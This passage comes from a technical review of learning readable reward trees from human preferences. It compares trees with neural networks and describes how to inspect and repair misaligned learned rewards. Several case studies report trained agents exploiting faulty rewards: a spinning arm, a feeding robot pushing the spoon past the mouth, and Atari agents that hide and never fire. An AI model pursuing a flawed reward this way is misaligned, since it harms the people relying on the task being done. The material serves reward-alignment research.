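None of these experiments included a neural network reward, so they can't separate the cost of using a tree from the cost of learning a reward at all. Bewley and colleagues made that comparison in a simulator where the agent controls a fast jet near a second aircraft. The oracle's reward is different in each of the three tasks:

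- **Follow:** The agent has to turn and fly in formation with the second aircraft. The true reward is a weighted sum of three features: the distance between the aircraft, the speed at which it changes and the angle between their upward directions.
- **Chase:** The second aircraft turns at random, and the agent has to stay behind it at a distance of 20. Besides penalties for the wrong distance, for losing sight of the other aircraft and for rolling, there is a penalty of 100 at every step below an altitude of 50.
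- **Land:** The agent has to approach a runway. The true reward has 11 weighted features and four penalties that apply only past a threshold.

Each run used 1,000 labels and 200 trajectories, so the oracle compared each new trajectory with about five earlier ones. Bewley and colleagues repeated every run ten times with three kinds of reward model: a neural network with 256 units per layer, a preference-split tree grown with the revised rule that counts wrongly predicted preferences, and a variance-split tree grown with the original rule.

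### The oracle regret ratio

The main measure was the oracle regret ratio. It compares an agent trained on the learned reward with one that uses the true reward and with one that acts at random:

oracle regret ratio = (G_true − G_learned) / (G_true − G_random)

Each G is the median true return of that agent. If the agent with the true reward has a return of −100, the random agent −600 and the agent with the learned reward −160, the ratio is 60 / 500 = 0.12. A ratio of 0 means that the agent with the learned reward did as well as the one with the true reward, and 1 means that it did no better than the random agent.

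The median ratios over the ten repeats were:

| Task | Neural network | Preference-split tree | Variance-split tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

A negative ratio means that the agent with the learned reward got a higher *true* return than the agent with the true reward. This can happen because PETS looks only ten steps ahead and tries a limited number of action sequences, so it can miss the best one even when it has the true reward. Bewley and colleagues suggest that a learned reward may guide it more clearly towards good behaviour. A value as small as −0.030 could also be partly due to chance.

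The ratio can make faults look small when the random agent is very bad. In the example above, the agent's penalties are 60% larger than necessary, yet the ratio is only 0.12. The random agent performed very poorly on all three aircraft tasks.

### What the trees lost

The preference-split tree trailed the network by 0.12 on Follow, 0.07 on Chase and 0.04 on Land, but it is far smaller. A tree with 20 leaves, about the size of those in the study, has 19 tests and 20 rewards, while the network has at least 70,000 weights.

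The tree did worst on Follow, the task with the simplest true reward. That reward rises steadily as the aircraft get closer, but a tree gives the same reward everywhere within a leaf. If a leaf covers distances from 40 to 70, an agent that closes in from 69 to 41 gets no extra reward until it drops below 40. A weighted sum of the right three features could represent the true reward exactly and would be easier to read. Bewley and colleagues did not test one, so part of the loss on Follow may come from using a tree rather than from requiring a readable model.

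Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap between trees and networks narrows as the true reward becomes more complex and less linear, though they say the idea needs further experiments. The three tasks fit this pattern but also differ in other ways.

On Follow and Land, the preference-split trees correctly predicted the direction of more preferences than the networks did, but the networks produced better agents. One possible reason is that a label depends only on how two complete trajectories rank, while the planner must choose between actions whose effects may be too small to cross one of the tree's thresholds.

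Bewley and colleagues also plotted 500 trajectories for the best of the ten runs of each model. Agents with the networks produced trajectories almost indistinguishable from those of agents with the true reward, and agents with the preference-split trees came close. In Chase, the agent with the preference-split tree dropped below the safe altitude in only eight trajectories. In Follow, the agent with the variance-split tree sometimes failed to reach its position or to level out. These plots somewhat overstate every model's performance, because they show only the run with the lowest regret ratio, which nobody can calculate without the true reward.

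### Fewer labels and more mistakes

Bewley and colleagues then varied the amount of data, running each setting five times. More than 1,000 labels or 200 trajectories brought little improvement. Cutting either number to a quarter caused no major drop for the networks or the preference-split trees.

The smaller budget of 250 labels is close to the minimum, since connecting 200 trajectories takes at least 199. That leaves only 51 labels for checking one part of the ranking against another. At ten labels a minute, 250 labels would take 25 minutes, but a pilot may need more than six seconds to compare two manoeuvres.

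Neither kind of model performed significantly worse until about 20% of the oracle's answers were wrong. For comparison, 11% to 13% of people's labels were wrong in Kompatscher and colleagues' experiment with the one-legged robot.

However, the oracle's mistakes were of a fairly harmless kind. They followed the Bradley-Terry model with an added temperature β, so the probability of a wrong answer was

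P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(gap / β))

where the gap is the difference between the two true returns. When the gap equals β, the oracle is wrong 27% of the time. When the gap is five times as large, it is wrong 0.7% of the time. Most mistakes therefore concern trajectories of similar quality, and swapping those does little damage to the ranking. People may also misunderstand the task or overlook a brief violation, which can produce wrong labels for pairs that are far apart. If many people make the same mistake, extra labels won't average it out.

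As the data got worse, the difference between networks and trees usually shifted in the trees' favour, except in rank correlation when the labels contained random mistakes. Bewley and colleagues conclude that trees are at least as robust as networks and may be slightly more so. Robustness here refers to how much performance each model lost, and the networks still did better in most of the tests.

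Bewley, Lawry and Richards's 2023 paper for aerospace engineers reports the same table of regret ratios, so it is not an independent replication. It does explain the purpose more fully. Expert pilots can recognise good handling but can't always explain it, and a readable reward could score a trainee's flight and give reasons for the score. The experiments still use oracles, and the paper leaves tests with real experts to future work. It also proposes fitting a separate tree for each expert so that a reader can see where the experts disagree.

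### The price in differentiable trees

Hard trees need meaningful features. Kalra and Brown tested whether differentiable trees could learn from images instead, which allows a second estimate of what readability costs. Their first image tasks were grid worlds in which every square shows a handwritten digit, and the digit is the reward for being there. The agent sees only the image. They trained policies on each learned reward in 100 different grids and expressed the return as a percentage of the best possible:

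| Reward model | Digits 0 to 3 | Digits 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 99.5% | 97.7% |
| Interpolation tree, soft output | 98.1% | 97.3% |
| Interpolation tree, hard output | 95.3% | 92.9% |
| Multi-class tree, soft or hard output | 71.7% | 79.6% |
| Random policy | 7.6% | 7.9% |

With interpolation leaves, most of the drop in performance came from the hard output. On ten digits, replacing the network with a soft tree lowered performance by 0.4 percentage points, and switching that tree to hard output, which is easier to trace, lowered it by another 4.4.

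The choice of leaf mattered more than either of these steps. Multi-class leaves, which choose from a fixed set of rewards, did about 18 to 28 points worse than the network, even though that set gave the tree the exact values of the true reward.

Despite its small loss, the ten-digit tree is hard to read. Each of its 15 internal nodes has a weight for each of the 784 pixels plus an offset, so these nodes alone contain 11,775 numbers.

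### Atari scores

Using readable trees reduced performance more on the Atari games Breakout and Beam Rider, where the input is a stack of four video frames. Kalra and Brown compared their trees with T-REX, an earlier method that fits a deep neural network to preferences. They trained each agent for 10 million steps, with ten random seeds per reward model, and tested it on 100 episodes. They fitted some trees with an additional penalty that encouraged each node to use both of its branches.

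The scores varied so much between seeds that the average can mislead. The table therefore also gives the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results:

| Reward model | Breakout: mean | Breakout: interquartile mean | Beam Rider: mean | Beam Rider: interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, no penalty | 20.2 | 12.8 | 237.2 | 94.9 |
| Hard tree, no penalty | 50.0 | 16.6 | 189.4 | 64.1 |
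| Soft tree, with penalty | 83.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 | 30.2 |
| Hard tree, with penalty | 51.5 | 15.0 | 107.6 | 7.6 |
| T-REX network | 58.3 | 48.9 | 323.1 | 254.9 |

The soft tree with the penalty has the highest mean on Breakout, but a few very good results account for much of it. By the interquartile mean, the best tree reached 60% of the network's score on Breakout and 37% on Beam Rider. These figures are on the high side because they use the best of four versions for each game. The penalty improved the soft tree's results on Breakout but worsened them on Beam Rider, so a designer would not have known in advance which version to use.

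The soft output produced the best tree for each game, but it was not always better than the hard output of the same tree. It won three of the four comparisons by interquartile mean, but only two by ordinary mean. This is reasonable evidence that soft outputs often train better on difficult tasks, but it isn't strong enough to predict which output will work better on a new task.

### Which comparisons are fair

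The aircraft study has the cleanest comparison, because Bewley and colleagues changed only the reward model and kept the planning agent, the oracle, the features and the number of labels the same. Its weakness is that both reward models received 30 features designed with the help of aerospace engineers, including every quantity that the oracles used, such as the distance between the aircraft.

The raw state consists of 37 numbers for positions, angles, speeds and accelerations. A network could learn to calculate distance from the two positions, but a tree that tests one number at a time could only approximate it with many splits. The regret ratios therefore measure how much using a tree increases regret after someone has already found good features. This kind of readability also requires the work of finding those features, which the study does not measure.

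Kalra and Brown's comparisons of networks and trees don't depend on designed features, and both kinds of model learned from the same preference data. But in the digit grids, the network had two layers of image filters and the trees had none. On Atari, the network had four layers and each tree node had one. Some of the gap may therefore come from the trees' weaker image processing rather than their structure.

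Their experiments also weren't designed to save labels. They used 2,000 training comparisons even for balancing a pole on a cart, with two inputs and a three-node tree. They didn't compare their trees with hard trees on a common task, so we can't tell from the two sets of results which kind of tree needs fewer labels.

Oracles supplied the labels in the aircraft tasks, the digit grids and the cart-and-pole task. For reward trees, the only evidence from people's labels so far is the survey and a few runs labelled by one of the authors.

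### Newer methods and planning a budget

These studies date from 2022 to 2024, and several newer methods are designed to extract more information from each answer. *Search-Based Credit Assignment* (2025) uses expert demonstrations, Kompatscher and colleagues (2025) use group comparisons, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) use features written by a language model.

These methods require different kinds of human input and were tested on different tasks, so the results don't show which one needs the least human work. They also fit neural networks or weighted sums, so their results can't be used to update the estimates for reward trees. Based on the aircraft study, which is still the most direct guide, a few hundred labels may be enough if the features are good and most mistakes occur when the options are nearly equal.

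To check whether a project needs more labels, a designer can, for example, collect 350, set aside 100 at random and fit separate trees to 60, 125 and 250 of the rest. If the tree fitted to 250 labels predicts the reserved labels clearly better than the others, more labels will probably help. If accuracy has levelled off but is still poor, the cause is more likely to be the features, the form of the reward or the choice of trajectories. Small differences mean little, because an accuracy of 80% on 100 labels has a standard error of four percentage points.

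## Finding a misaligned objective in a learned reward

A learned reward can predict nearly all of the held-out labels and still teach an agent the wrong behaviour. The held-out labels compare the same kind of trajectories as the training labels, so they can't test how the reward scores unrecorded behaviour. Reinforcement learning then steers the agent towards whatever behaviour scores highest, even if it was never recorded. If the reward is readable, a person can look for scoring errors in its rules, often before training an agent.

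### Accurate rewards that produce bad agents

One cause of a misaligned objective is causal confusion, in which the reward function rewards something that merely occurred together with good behaviour in the data. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) measures the harm this does in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on the patient's arm.

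For each task, they trained an expert on the true reward and replaced a share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. This gave trajectories of widely varying quality. An oracle compared all 52,326 pairs among 324 of them, which would take a person 87 hours at ten labels a minute. Tien and colleagues fitted a neural network to the labels, tested it on 1,770 pairs of new trajectories and trained agents on it. The agents' results are averages over three runs:

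| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success: agent with learned reward | Success: agent with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In Reacher, the learned reward gave a return of 45.0 to the agent trained on it and 3.4 to the agent trained on the true reward. The bad behaviour scored higher, so the training algorithm did not cause it, and more training would not have helped.

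The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. In the data, steps with fast-moving joints had slightly higher true rewards on average, so the network learned to give a small reward for speed. The agent then spun much faster than the arms in the data had.

The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the patient's mouth and sometimes past it, behind the head. A simplified version in one dimension shows why. Let x be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the mouth, negative in front of the face, 0 at the mouth and positive behind it. The spoon should be close to the mouth, so a good reward is −|x|. But when x is negative, −|x| equals x. A learned reward of x therefore ranks every pair of trajectories correctly if both stay in front of the face, as most of the recorded ones did. When the spoon is 20 cm behind the mouth, the good reward is −20 and the learned reward is +20.

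More labels did not reliably solve the problem. Going from 780 labels to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in itch scratching.

Tien and colleagues also varied the inputs. Removing every feature that has no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds, made the Reacher agent much better. It didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which does affect the true reward. In another feeding test, they hid the information about the food. Success fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time with the same information hidden, so the failure came from leaving the food out of the learned reward's inputs, not the agent's.

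Mistaken labels also made the agents much worse while test accuracy stayed high, even in runs where fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. In the aircraft tasks, by contrast, networks and trees tolerated about 20% wrong labels. This may be because the aircraft agents' own trajectories kept entering the comparisons, so new labels could correct an error that an agent had begun to exploit.

To diagnose the networks, Tien and colleagues took an agent already trained on the faulty reward and calculated how much the reward changed with each input at every step of its trajectories. In feeding, the reward kept rising as x increased, although it should have started to decrease once x was behind the head. In a reward tree, the same fault might appear as a high-reward leaf for "x above −5 cm" with no upper limit. A reader could notice the missing limit before training an agent on the reward.

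### How to inspect a reward tree

The published case studies suggest a procedure with five steps:

1. Read every rule and ask whether the person who gave the labels would endorse it. Check the sides on which a leaf has no limit.
2. Look for features that should matter but appear in no rule. It helps to list them before looking at the tree.
3. Draw the leaves as coloured regions and draw the agent's trajectories over them.
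4. Plot the number of steps that the agent spends in each leaf, and the reward it earns there, for every episode of training.
5. Trace any suspect leaf back to the steps inside it, the trajectories they came from and the labels on those trajectories.

A drawing can hide errors if the tree tests more than two features. Bewley and Lecue project all the leaves onto two features and average the colours where leaves overlap, giving more weight to leaves with more recorded steps. A good leaf with many steps can therefore hide a bad leaf with few steps in the drawing, but not in the written rules.

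### RoboCar: a corridor and a car facing the wrong way

In RoboCar, a car has to drive round four obstacles to a goal whose position changes from episode to episode. The agents trained on the survey labels sometimes reached the goal, but at other times they made no move towards it. Bewley and Lecue looked for the cause in the reward tree. Its eight leaves depend on the distance to the goal, the car's vertical position on the map (y) and the goal's bearing, which is the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the goal:

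| Situation of the car | Reward |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.16 from the goal | Highest |
| Between 1.16 and 5.84 from the goal | Positive but smaller |
| Farther away, with y below −1.64 or above 1.68 | Negative (two leaves) |
| Farther away, with y inside those limits, facing more than about 124° away from the goal | Positive (two leaves) |
| Farther away, with y inside those limits, facing less than about 124° away from the goal | Negative (two leaves) |

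The rules about distance make sense for a car meant to reach the goal, but the others do not. Those others penalise the car for leaving a narrow horizontal corridor and, inside the corridor, reward it for facing away from the goal.

The corridor arises because the car always starts at y = 0, facing right, which makes goals on the right easier to reach. In most of the successful recorded trajectories, the car drove straight ahead and rarely left the corridor. Because each trajectory's credit was split equally among its steps, steps inside the corridor got higher rewards than steps outside it. Bewley and Lecue conclude that these rules would not have appeared if the car had started differently or the data had been better balanced.

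The paper attributes the reward for facing away from the goal to the obstacles. Many successful cars first turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle. Many unsuccessful cars drove straight at the goal and got stuck against an obstacle, which added dozens of steps from bad trajectories to the leaves for facing the goal. Far from the goal, a step facing it was therefore more likely to come from a bad trajectory than a good one.

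The bearing thresholds support this explanation. They are −2.15 and 2.18 radians, almost the same angle on either side. Chance would probably not produce such a close match, so the thresholds more likely reflect something systematic in the task.

Another problem is that the tree has no rule penalising contact with obstacles. The state includes a signal for contact, and such a rule would have separated the stuck cars from the others directly. Bewley and Lecue suggest that the survey participants may not have penalised collisions consistently, but they aren't sure. They also couldn't explain the last split on the bearing, at −0.676 radians, and attribute it to chance because it has no counterpart on the other side.

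### A wrong reward or a stuck agent

An agent can behave badly because the learned reward is higher for bad behaviour or because training failed to find the behaviour with the highest reward. To tell which, a designer can score a successful trajectory and the agent's own with the learned reward. If the agent's trajectory scores higher, as in the three tasks of Tien and colleagues, the reward ranks the two incorrectly. If the successful trajectory scores higher, training has not found the behaviour with the highest reward.

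RoboCar involved both problems. The highest reward per step was at the goal, so an agent that drove there quickly could have outscored one that sat in the corridor facing away. But the misaligned leaves made the goal harder to discover. As an invented example, suppose the reward per step is 1 at the goal, 0.3 in the corridor facing away and −0.5 outside the corridor. An agent that sits in the corridor facing away for all 200 steps earns 60. An agent that spends 40 steps outside the corridor and then 160 at the goal earns −20 + 160 = 140, but if it stops before reaching the goal, it has only negative rewards to learn from.

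Bewley and Lecue's plots of one agent's training match this account. By episode 50, the agent had learned to avoid the two leaves outside the corridor. After that it explored less and spent most of its time in the two leaves that reward facing away. Its visits to the leaf at the goal increased slowly, peaked around episode 700 of 1,000 and then declined. An ordinary learning curve adds up the rewards from all the leaves, so it can't show which ones the agent relies on.

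The learned return of a single episode can also be misleading. Bewley and Lecue listed the leaves the car visited in episodes 950 and 975, both among the top 10% by learned return. In episode 950, the car earned its reward close to the goal. In episode 975, it stayed in one leaf throughout, driving straight ahead with the goal behind it.

A successful FoodLava run, in which an oracle labelled trajectories as the agent trained, shows how the same plots look when the reward is right. The best leaf covered x ≥ 7.95 and y ≥ 8.06, close to the food's region of x ≥ 8 and y ≥ 8. At episode 100, the agent split its time about equally between this leaf and another. By about episode 250, it spent most of its time in the best leaf. It still occasionally got stuck in a different leaf and failed, but these failures came from the agent's policy, so changing the reward's thresholds would not have been the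 obvious remedy.

### FoodLava: reward for getting most of the way

The offline FoodLava run with survey labels failed because a single leaf gave a large positive reward to the whole upper third of the maze, while the food occupies only one corner of it. The agent learned to get through most of the maze but got no additional reward for continuing to the food.

Bewley and Lecue think causal confusion is the likely cause. Most recorded trajectories that reached the upper third went on to the food, so the data supported rewarding the upper third almost as strongly as rewarding the food. Recordings of agents that entered the upper third and stopped there would have provided evidence to distinguish the two.

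On the learning curve, this run looked like a complete failure. The true reward is 0 outside the food and the lava, so an agent that stops just before the food earns no more than one that never leaves the middle of the maze. Drawing the trajectories over the regions showed that the agent had solved most of the navigation problem and that the error was in the size of one leaf.

### Missing rules and silent misalignment

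A missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong one. In Bewley and Lecue's first online run of LunarLander with human labels, the tree gave a high reward for being close to the ground. Each threshold on height looked reasonable, but no rule made the reward depend on vertical speed, so the agent came down fast and crashed.

A feature missing from a reward tree isn't always an error. None of the trees that Bewley and Lecue fitted to people's labels tested an action, such as the throttle or the steering angle, and agents still learned to balance the pendulum and land the spacecraft. Whoever inspects the tree has to judge whether the missing feature matters to the task.

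The crashes in LunarLander revealed the problem, but in silent misalignment the agent behaves well in its training conditions despite a misaligned reward. Kalra and Brown compare this to a silent bug in a program and demonstrate it on CartPole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on top. The true reward is 1 for each step on which the pole is within 12° of vertical *and* the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre of the track, and 0 otherwise.

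A random policy generated the trajectories for comparison, and the pole usually fell long before the cart reached its limit. The labels therefore contained plenty of evidence about the pole but almost none about the cart. Kalra and Brown also removed the signal that normally ends an episode when the pole or cart exceeds its limit, because it would have revealed part of the true reward.

They fitted a differentiable tree with three internal nodes and drew each node's routing probability over the cart's position and the pole's angle. Most of the routing depended on the angle, and small angles led to a reward of 1. No boundary corresponded to the limits at −2.4 and 2.4. Kalra and Brown then ran agents from the usual starting positions near the centre and from positions between 2.35 and 2.45, at the edge of the permitted range. The maximum score was 200, and the averages over ten runs were:

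| Reward | Start near the centre | Start at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, soft output | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Tree, hard output | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |

The agents with the tree did as well or nearly as well as the agent with the true reward when the cart started at the centre, so a test from there would have revealed no problem. When the cart started at the edge, they learned to balance the pole but did not keep the cart within the limits.

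The neural network had the same fault. A few better runs raised its average at the edge to 20.7, but the average of the middle half of runs was only 8.8. Its lower score at the centre has a different cause. In three of the ten runs, the agent seems to have forgotten what it had learned. Both rewards were misaligned because of the data. The tree's advantage was that a reader could see the missing boundary before any agent had trained on the reward, but only if they knew that the cart's position mattered.

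### Reading two Atari rewards before training

Kalra and Brown also inspected their trees for the Atari games before using them to train agents. They looked at the states that each node was most and least likely to send to its left branch.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and scores whenever the ball hits one. The tree's first node separated states with many missing bricks from states with few, and the tree assigned higher reward to the states with many missing. Kalra and Brown found no evidence that any node detected the ball hitting a brick.

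Hitting bricks and opening gaps in the wall usually go together, since every hit removes a brick. But a hit scores only once, while a gap can earn reward on every later step. An agent that had cleared part of the wall might gain more from keeping the ball in play than from hitting the remaining bricks. Kalra and Brown call this another case of silent misalignment because the trained agents appeared to play as intended. The scores give limited support for that description of their play, since the best tree reached only 60% of the neural network's interquartile mean.

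In Beam Rider, the player shoots enemy ships. The tree's first node sensibly separated states where the player hits a ship from states where it misses. The next node gave a reward of 1 when a shot looked about to hit a ship, but 0 when it had just hit one. A yellow flash appears when a ship is destroyed, and Kalra and Brown found that the screen also flashes yellow when the player loses a life. They concluded that the learned reward had probably associated the flash with losing a life. Refitting the tree with a penalty that encourages balanced use of the branches did not remove the error.

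This misalignment showed in the trained agents' behavior. In various runs, they moved to one end of the screen and never fired. They survived by avoiding hits but scored nothing. Agents trained on the neural network reward did the same, but Kalra and Brown couldn't diagnose that reward before training.

The reading correctly predicted that something would go wrong, but not exactly what. A reward for shots that are about to hit could also have produced an agent that fires constantly. The explanation about the flash is also untested. Kalra and Brown could have tested it by recolouring one of the two flashes in the recorded frames and checking whether the reward changed.

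### Tracing a leaf to its labels

When a rule in a hard tree with equal shares looks suspicious, the reader can check the evidence for it by tracing a leaf's reward back through the quality estimates to the labels. Bewley and colleagues did this with a 17-leaf tree for Chase, the task in which a jet has to stay behind another one.

As mentioned earlier, leaf 13's reward comes from a single step of the eighth-best trajectory. Each trajectory appeared in about ten comparisons on average, so this reward depends mainly on about ten oracle judgments of one whole flight, none of which assessed that step separately. A reader can discount the leaf for this reason, whether or not its rule is plausible.

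The penalty for flying below an altitude of 50 has much better support, from the 49 unanimous comparisons already mentioned. A few of these are more informative than the rest because the preferred trajectory had a low estimated quality overall, which suggests that the other trajectory's low flight outweighed the preferred one's faults. However, the low-altitude steps came from only four trajectories. If those four shared another fault, the comparisons would not show which fault the oracle was penalising.

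Bewley and colleagues also used the tree to explain the rewards along a single flight, one of the few trajectories that dropped below the safe altitude. Over its first 16 steps, the reward rose gradually as the jet closed the distance to between 43.3 and 73. The reward then fell sharply when the jet crossed the altitude threshold. The rules behind each change fit into a few lines of text, and the changes closely followed the oracle's rewards.

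Bewley and colleagues also compared the tree with the oracle's formula and found that it used all four of the oracle's features in broadly the right direction. But the oracle's ideal distance is 20, and the lowest distance in any of the tree's rules is 43.3, so those rules can't distinguish a jet at 20 from one at 40 or one about to collide. Bewley and colleagues think the data may have contained too few comparisons on this point.

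Some leaves group steps that deserve different rewards. Most steps in leaf 16 were good, but a few had very low rewards from the oracle, possibly because the jet was flying too low. A further split on altitude might have separated them. These exceptions can't be seen in the overall correlation between the tree's rewards and the oracle's, which was 0.903.

### What reading could not settle

The Chase tree also tests features that the oracle doesn't use, such as the closing speed, which is positive when the jets are moving apart. Bewley and colleagues regard this as a sign of causal confusion, but point out that it may be useful. A penalty for moving apart can guide the agent towards the other jet before it crosses a distance threshold. The agent trained on this tree did slightly better than the one trained on the oracle's reward. A reader can see that a rule differs from the true objective,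 but may need to remove the rule and train another agent to find out whether it does harm.

In nearly all these cases, the investigators already knew the true reward. Bewley and colleagues could tell that a distance of 20 was missing from the tree because they had the oracle's formula to compare it with. Kalra and Brown knew the CartPole limits and why their data were biased. Bewley and Lecue had built RoboCar themselves and began their diagnosis after seeing the agent fail. In a real project, the person inspecting the learned reward has only an informal idea of the objective. A missing penalty for flying too low might still be obvious to a pilot, but a threshold at 43.3 instead of 20 might look like a reasonable preference.

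The way the cases were selected also limits what they can prove. Bewley and Lecue picked the RoboCar run to illustrate failure, and the Chase tree was the best of ten. Only the successful FoodLava run was chosen at random, from five repeats. None of the studies counted the errors readers missed or the good rules they rejected, so the cases show that reading a learned reward can find a misaligned objective but not how often it does.

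An agent can be misaligned even when its reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) distinguishes causal confusion in a learned reward from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns to pursue the wrong goal. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent rewarded for collecting the coin can learn simply to run right, and may run past the coin if it later appears somewhere else. Inspecting the reward would not reveal this fault, because the reward is correctly given for getting the coin. To find it, someone has to move the coin and watch the agent.

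## Correcting the objective and checking the correction

A designer who has found an error in a reward tree can collect more labels, record different trajectories, add a feature or edit the tree directly. The right choice depends on the cause of the error:

| Fault | Typical sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Too few labels in a region | A leaf depends on a handful of steps or trajectories | Record more behaviour there and compare it with behaviour elsewhere |
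| Correlated data | A rule rewards something irrelevant that good trajectories had in common | Add trajectories that break the link |
| Missing feature | People consistently prefer one of two trajectories that every possible tree scores the same | Add the feature and refit the tree |
| Reward fixed too early | The learned return stays high while the agent's behaviour gets worse | Keep labelling the agent's latest trajectories |
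| Wrong threshold | A leaf extends past the region it should cover | Compare trajectories that stop on either side of the correct boundary, or edit the threshold |
| Agent fails to pursue a sound reward | A successful trajectory has a higher learned return than the agent's own | Keep the reward and change the exploration, the starting positions or the length of training |

A tree can lack a rule even when the state includes the feature the rule needs. The tree from the first online LunarLander run had no rule about vertical speed, but the state included vertical speed, so better labels could supply the rule. If the state had included only height, no number of labels could have supplied it, but the designer could have calculated vertical speed from successive heights and refitted the tree to the old labels.

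Ordinary labelling can also correct a threshold. Between the eighth and tenth batches of labels in the successful FoodLava run with an oracle, the algorithm split a leaf, merged it back and then split it at a different threshold. This produced the leaf that matched the food almost exactly.

### Fixing the reward too early

As mentioned earlier, true performance declined in the online runs in which Bewley and Lecue stopped labelling after 100 episodes. Their second runs had a longer labelling period but the same budget of 600 labels and the same total number of episodes:

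| Run | Episodes with labelling | Episodes on the fixed reward | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoodLava, first | 100 | 300 | Gradually declined after labelling ended |
| FoodLava, second | 300 | 100 | Nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward |
| LunarLander, first | 100 | 100 | Gradually declined after labelling ended |
| LunarLander, second | 190 | 10 | Nearly matched an agent trained on the true reward |

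The rewards in the first runs were only partly right, so further training made the agents better at earning reward and worse at the task.

After the longer labelling period, the leaf with the highest reward in FoodLava covered a much smaller region that no longer extended past the food, so the agent had to enter the food to earn the highest reward. In LunarLander, the second tree gave a positive reward for descending slowly and a negative one for a vertical velocity beyond −0.55. The agent learned to slow down gradually as it approached the ground.

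The second runs had more opportunity for correction because their batch schedule left most of the labels for behaviour after episode 100, where the first runs had none. The fraction of labels that arrive in the first 100 of n labelled episodes is about (100 × 99) / (n(n − 1)). With n = 300, this is 11%, or 66 labels, which leaves 534 for later behaviour. With n = 190, it leaves about 435. The drawback is that the first batch in the longer FoodLava run contains only one label.

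The LunarLander result is weaker evidence than it looks because its second run had only ten episodes on the fixed reward, which barely tests whether performance would decline later. FoodLava's 100 episodes are a better test, though the first agent trained for three times as long after labelling ended. The author who labelled the second runs had already seen what went wrong in the first.

### Rebalancing the data

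Correcting causal confusion requires different data, because more labels on the same trajectories may only repeat the misleading pattern. For example, a dataset might contain 20 trajectories of ten steps each, half of them good, with an estimated quality of +1, and half bad, with −1. Dividing each trajectory's quality equally among its steps gives every step of a good trajectory 0.1 and every step of a bad one −0.1.

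Suppose that nine good and three bad trajectories stay in a corridor, while one good and seven bad ones stay outside it. The average reward per step is then

corridor: (9 × 0.1 − 3 × 0.1) / 12 = 0.05

outside: (1 × 0.1 − 7 × 0.1) / 8 = −0.075

The tree would reward the agent for staying in the corridor even if nobody cares whether it stays there. Adding eight good and two bad trajectories outside the corridor, and six bad ones inside, gives each region nine good and nine bad trajectories, so both rewards become 0.

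The rule would also disappear. Before the additions, splitting the steps by corridor reduces the squared error from 2.0 to 1.25. Afterwards, the error is 3.6 with or without the split, so the algorithm would not choose it. Another test, such as distance to the goal, can then replace it if that test separates good trajectories from bad ones.

The correction needs both the bad trajectories inside the corridor and the good ones outside it. An agent trained on the faulty reward would readily produce the six bad ones, but adding only those would leave the outside reward at −0.075, so the agent would still lose reward by leaving. The good ones have to come from another source. In RoboCar, for example, the designer could vary the car's starting direction so that successful routes no longer follow one corridor. Connecting the 16 new trajectories to the old ones also requires at least 16 labels.

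Rebalancing can also remove a correct rule. If the corridor were a road and the person wanted the car to stay on it, the same 16 trajectories would hide a real preference. The designer therefore has to decide that a feature is irrelevant before balancing the data on it.

Bewley and Lecue recommend either rebalancing or labelling online, but they did not test rebalancing. In an online RoboCar run with an oracle, the final tree rewarded the car for being close to the goal and for facing it, whereas the tree from the survey rewarded facing away. This supports labelling online, but the labels also came from an oracle instead of a survey, which may have contributed to the improvement.

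### Editing a rule by hand

A designer can also change a threshold, give a leaf a new reward, or add or remove a test. In the first LunarLander run, the designer could have split the leaf for low heights at a vertical velocity of −0.55 and penalised the faster side. This takes minutes and requires no labels. Bewley and Lecue collected new labels instead, so their experiments don't measure how well hand edits work.

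The size of an edited reward is easy to misjudge. If the other leaves give between −0.01 and 0.01 per step, a penalty of −1 for one fast step cancels 100 steps in the best leaf, so an agent that can't yet land gently may learn to stay in the air. With a penalty of −0.01, a single step in the best leaf makes up for a fast step. Before training, the designer should calculate the total reward for a gentle landing, a crash and a flight that never lands, and check that they rank in the right order.

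Moving a threshold also affects the neighbouring leaf. If a designer shrinks FoodLava's top leaf, the strip below the food joins another leaf. That leaf's reward came from an average that did not include steps in the strip, so it may be too high or too low for them.

Editing the reward by hand also brings back the trial and error that preference learning was meant to replace. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes the usual cycle, in which a designer writes a reward, trains an agent, watches it and edits the reward to remove unwanted incentives. The paper conjectures that this process can eventually work but is slow and requires expertise that many task specialists lack. A readable tree should shorten the cycle by showing the designer which rule to edit.

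New labels can undo a designer's edits to the reward tree. At every update, Bewley and Lecue's algorithm recalculates the reward in each leaf from the labels, overwriting any reward the designer has set. It also prunes any test the designer added if the labels do not justify the extra leaf. The 2022 version regrows the tree from a single leaf, which discards every edit.

To make the change last, the designer can turn it into data by having people compare fast landings with slow ones, or store the edit as a separate term and add it to the tree's output. With a separate term, later labels may lead the tree to penalise fast landings too, so the total reward penalises them twice. To prevent this, the fitting algorithm has to subtract the separate term's effect from the estimated quality of each trajectory before fitting the tree.

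### Learning a correction

An algorithm can learn the separate term from comparisons. In *Repairing Reward Functions*, the method is called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It keeps the original reward and adds a correction g, which is a neural network:

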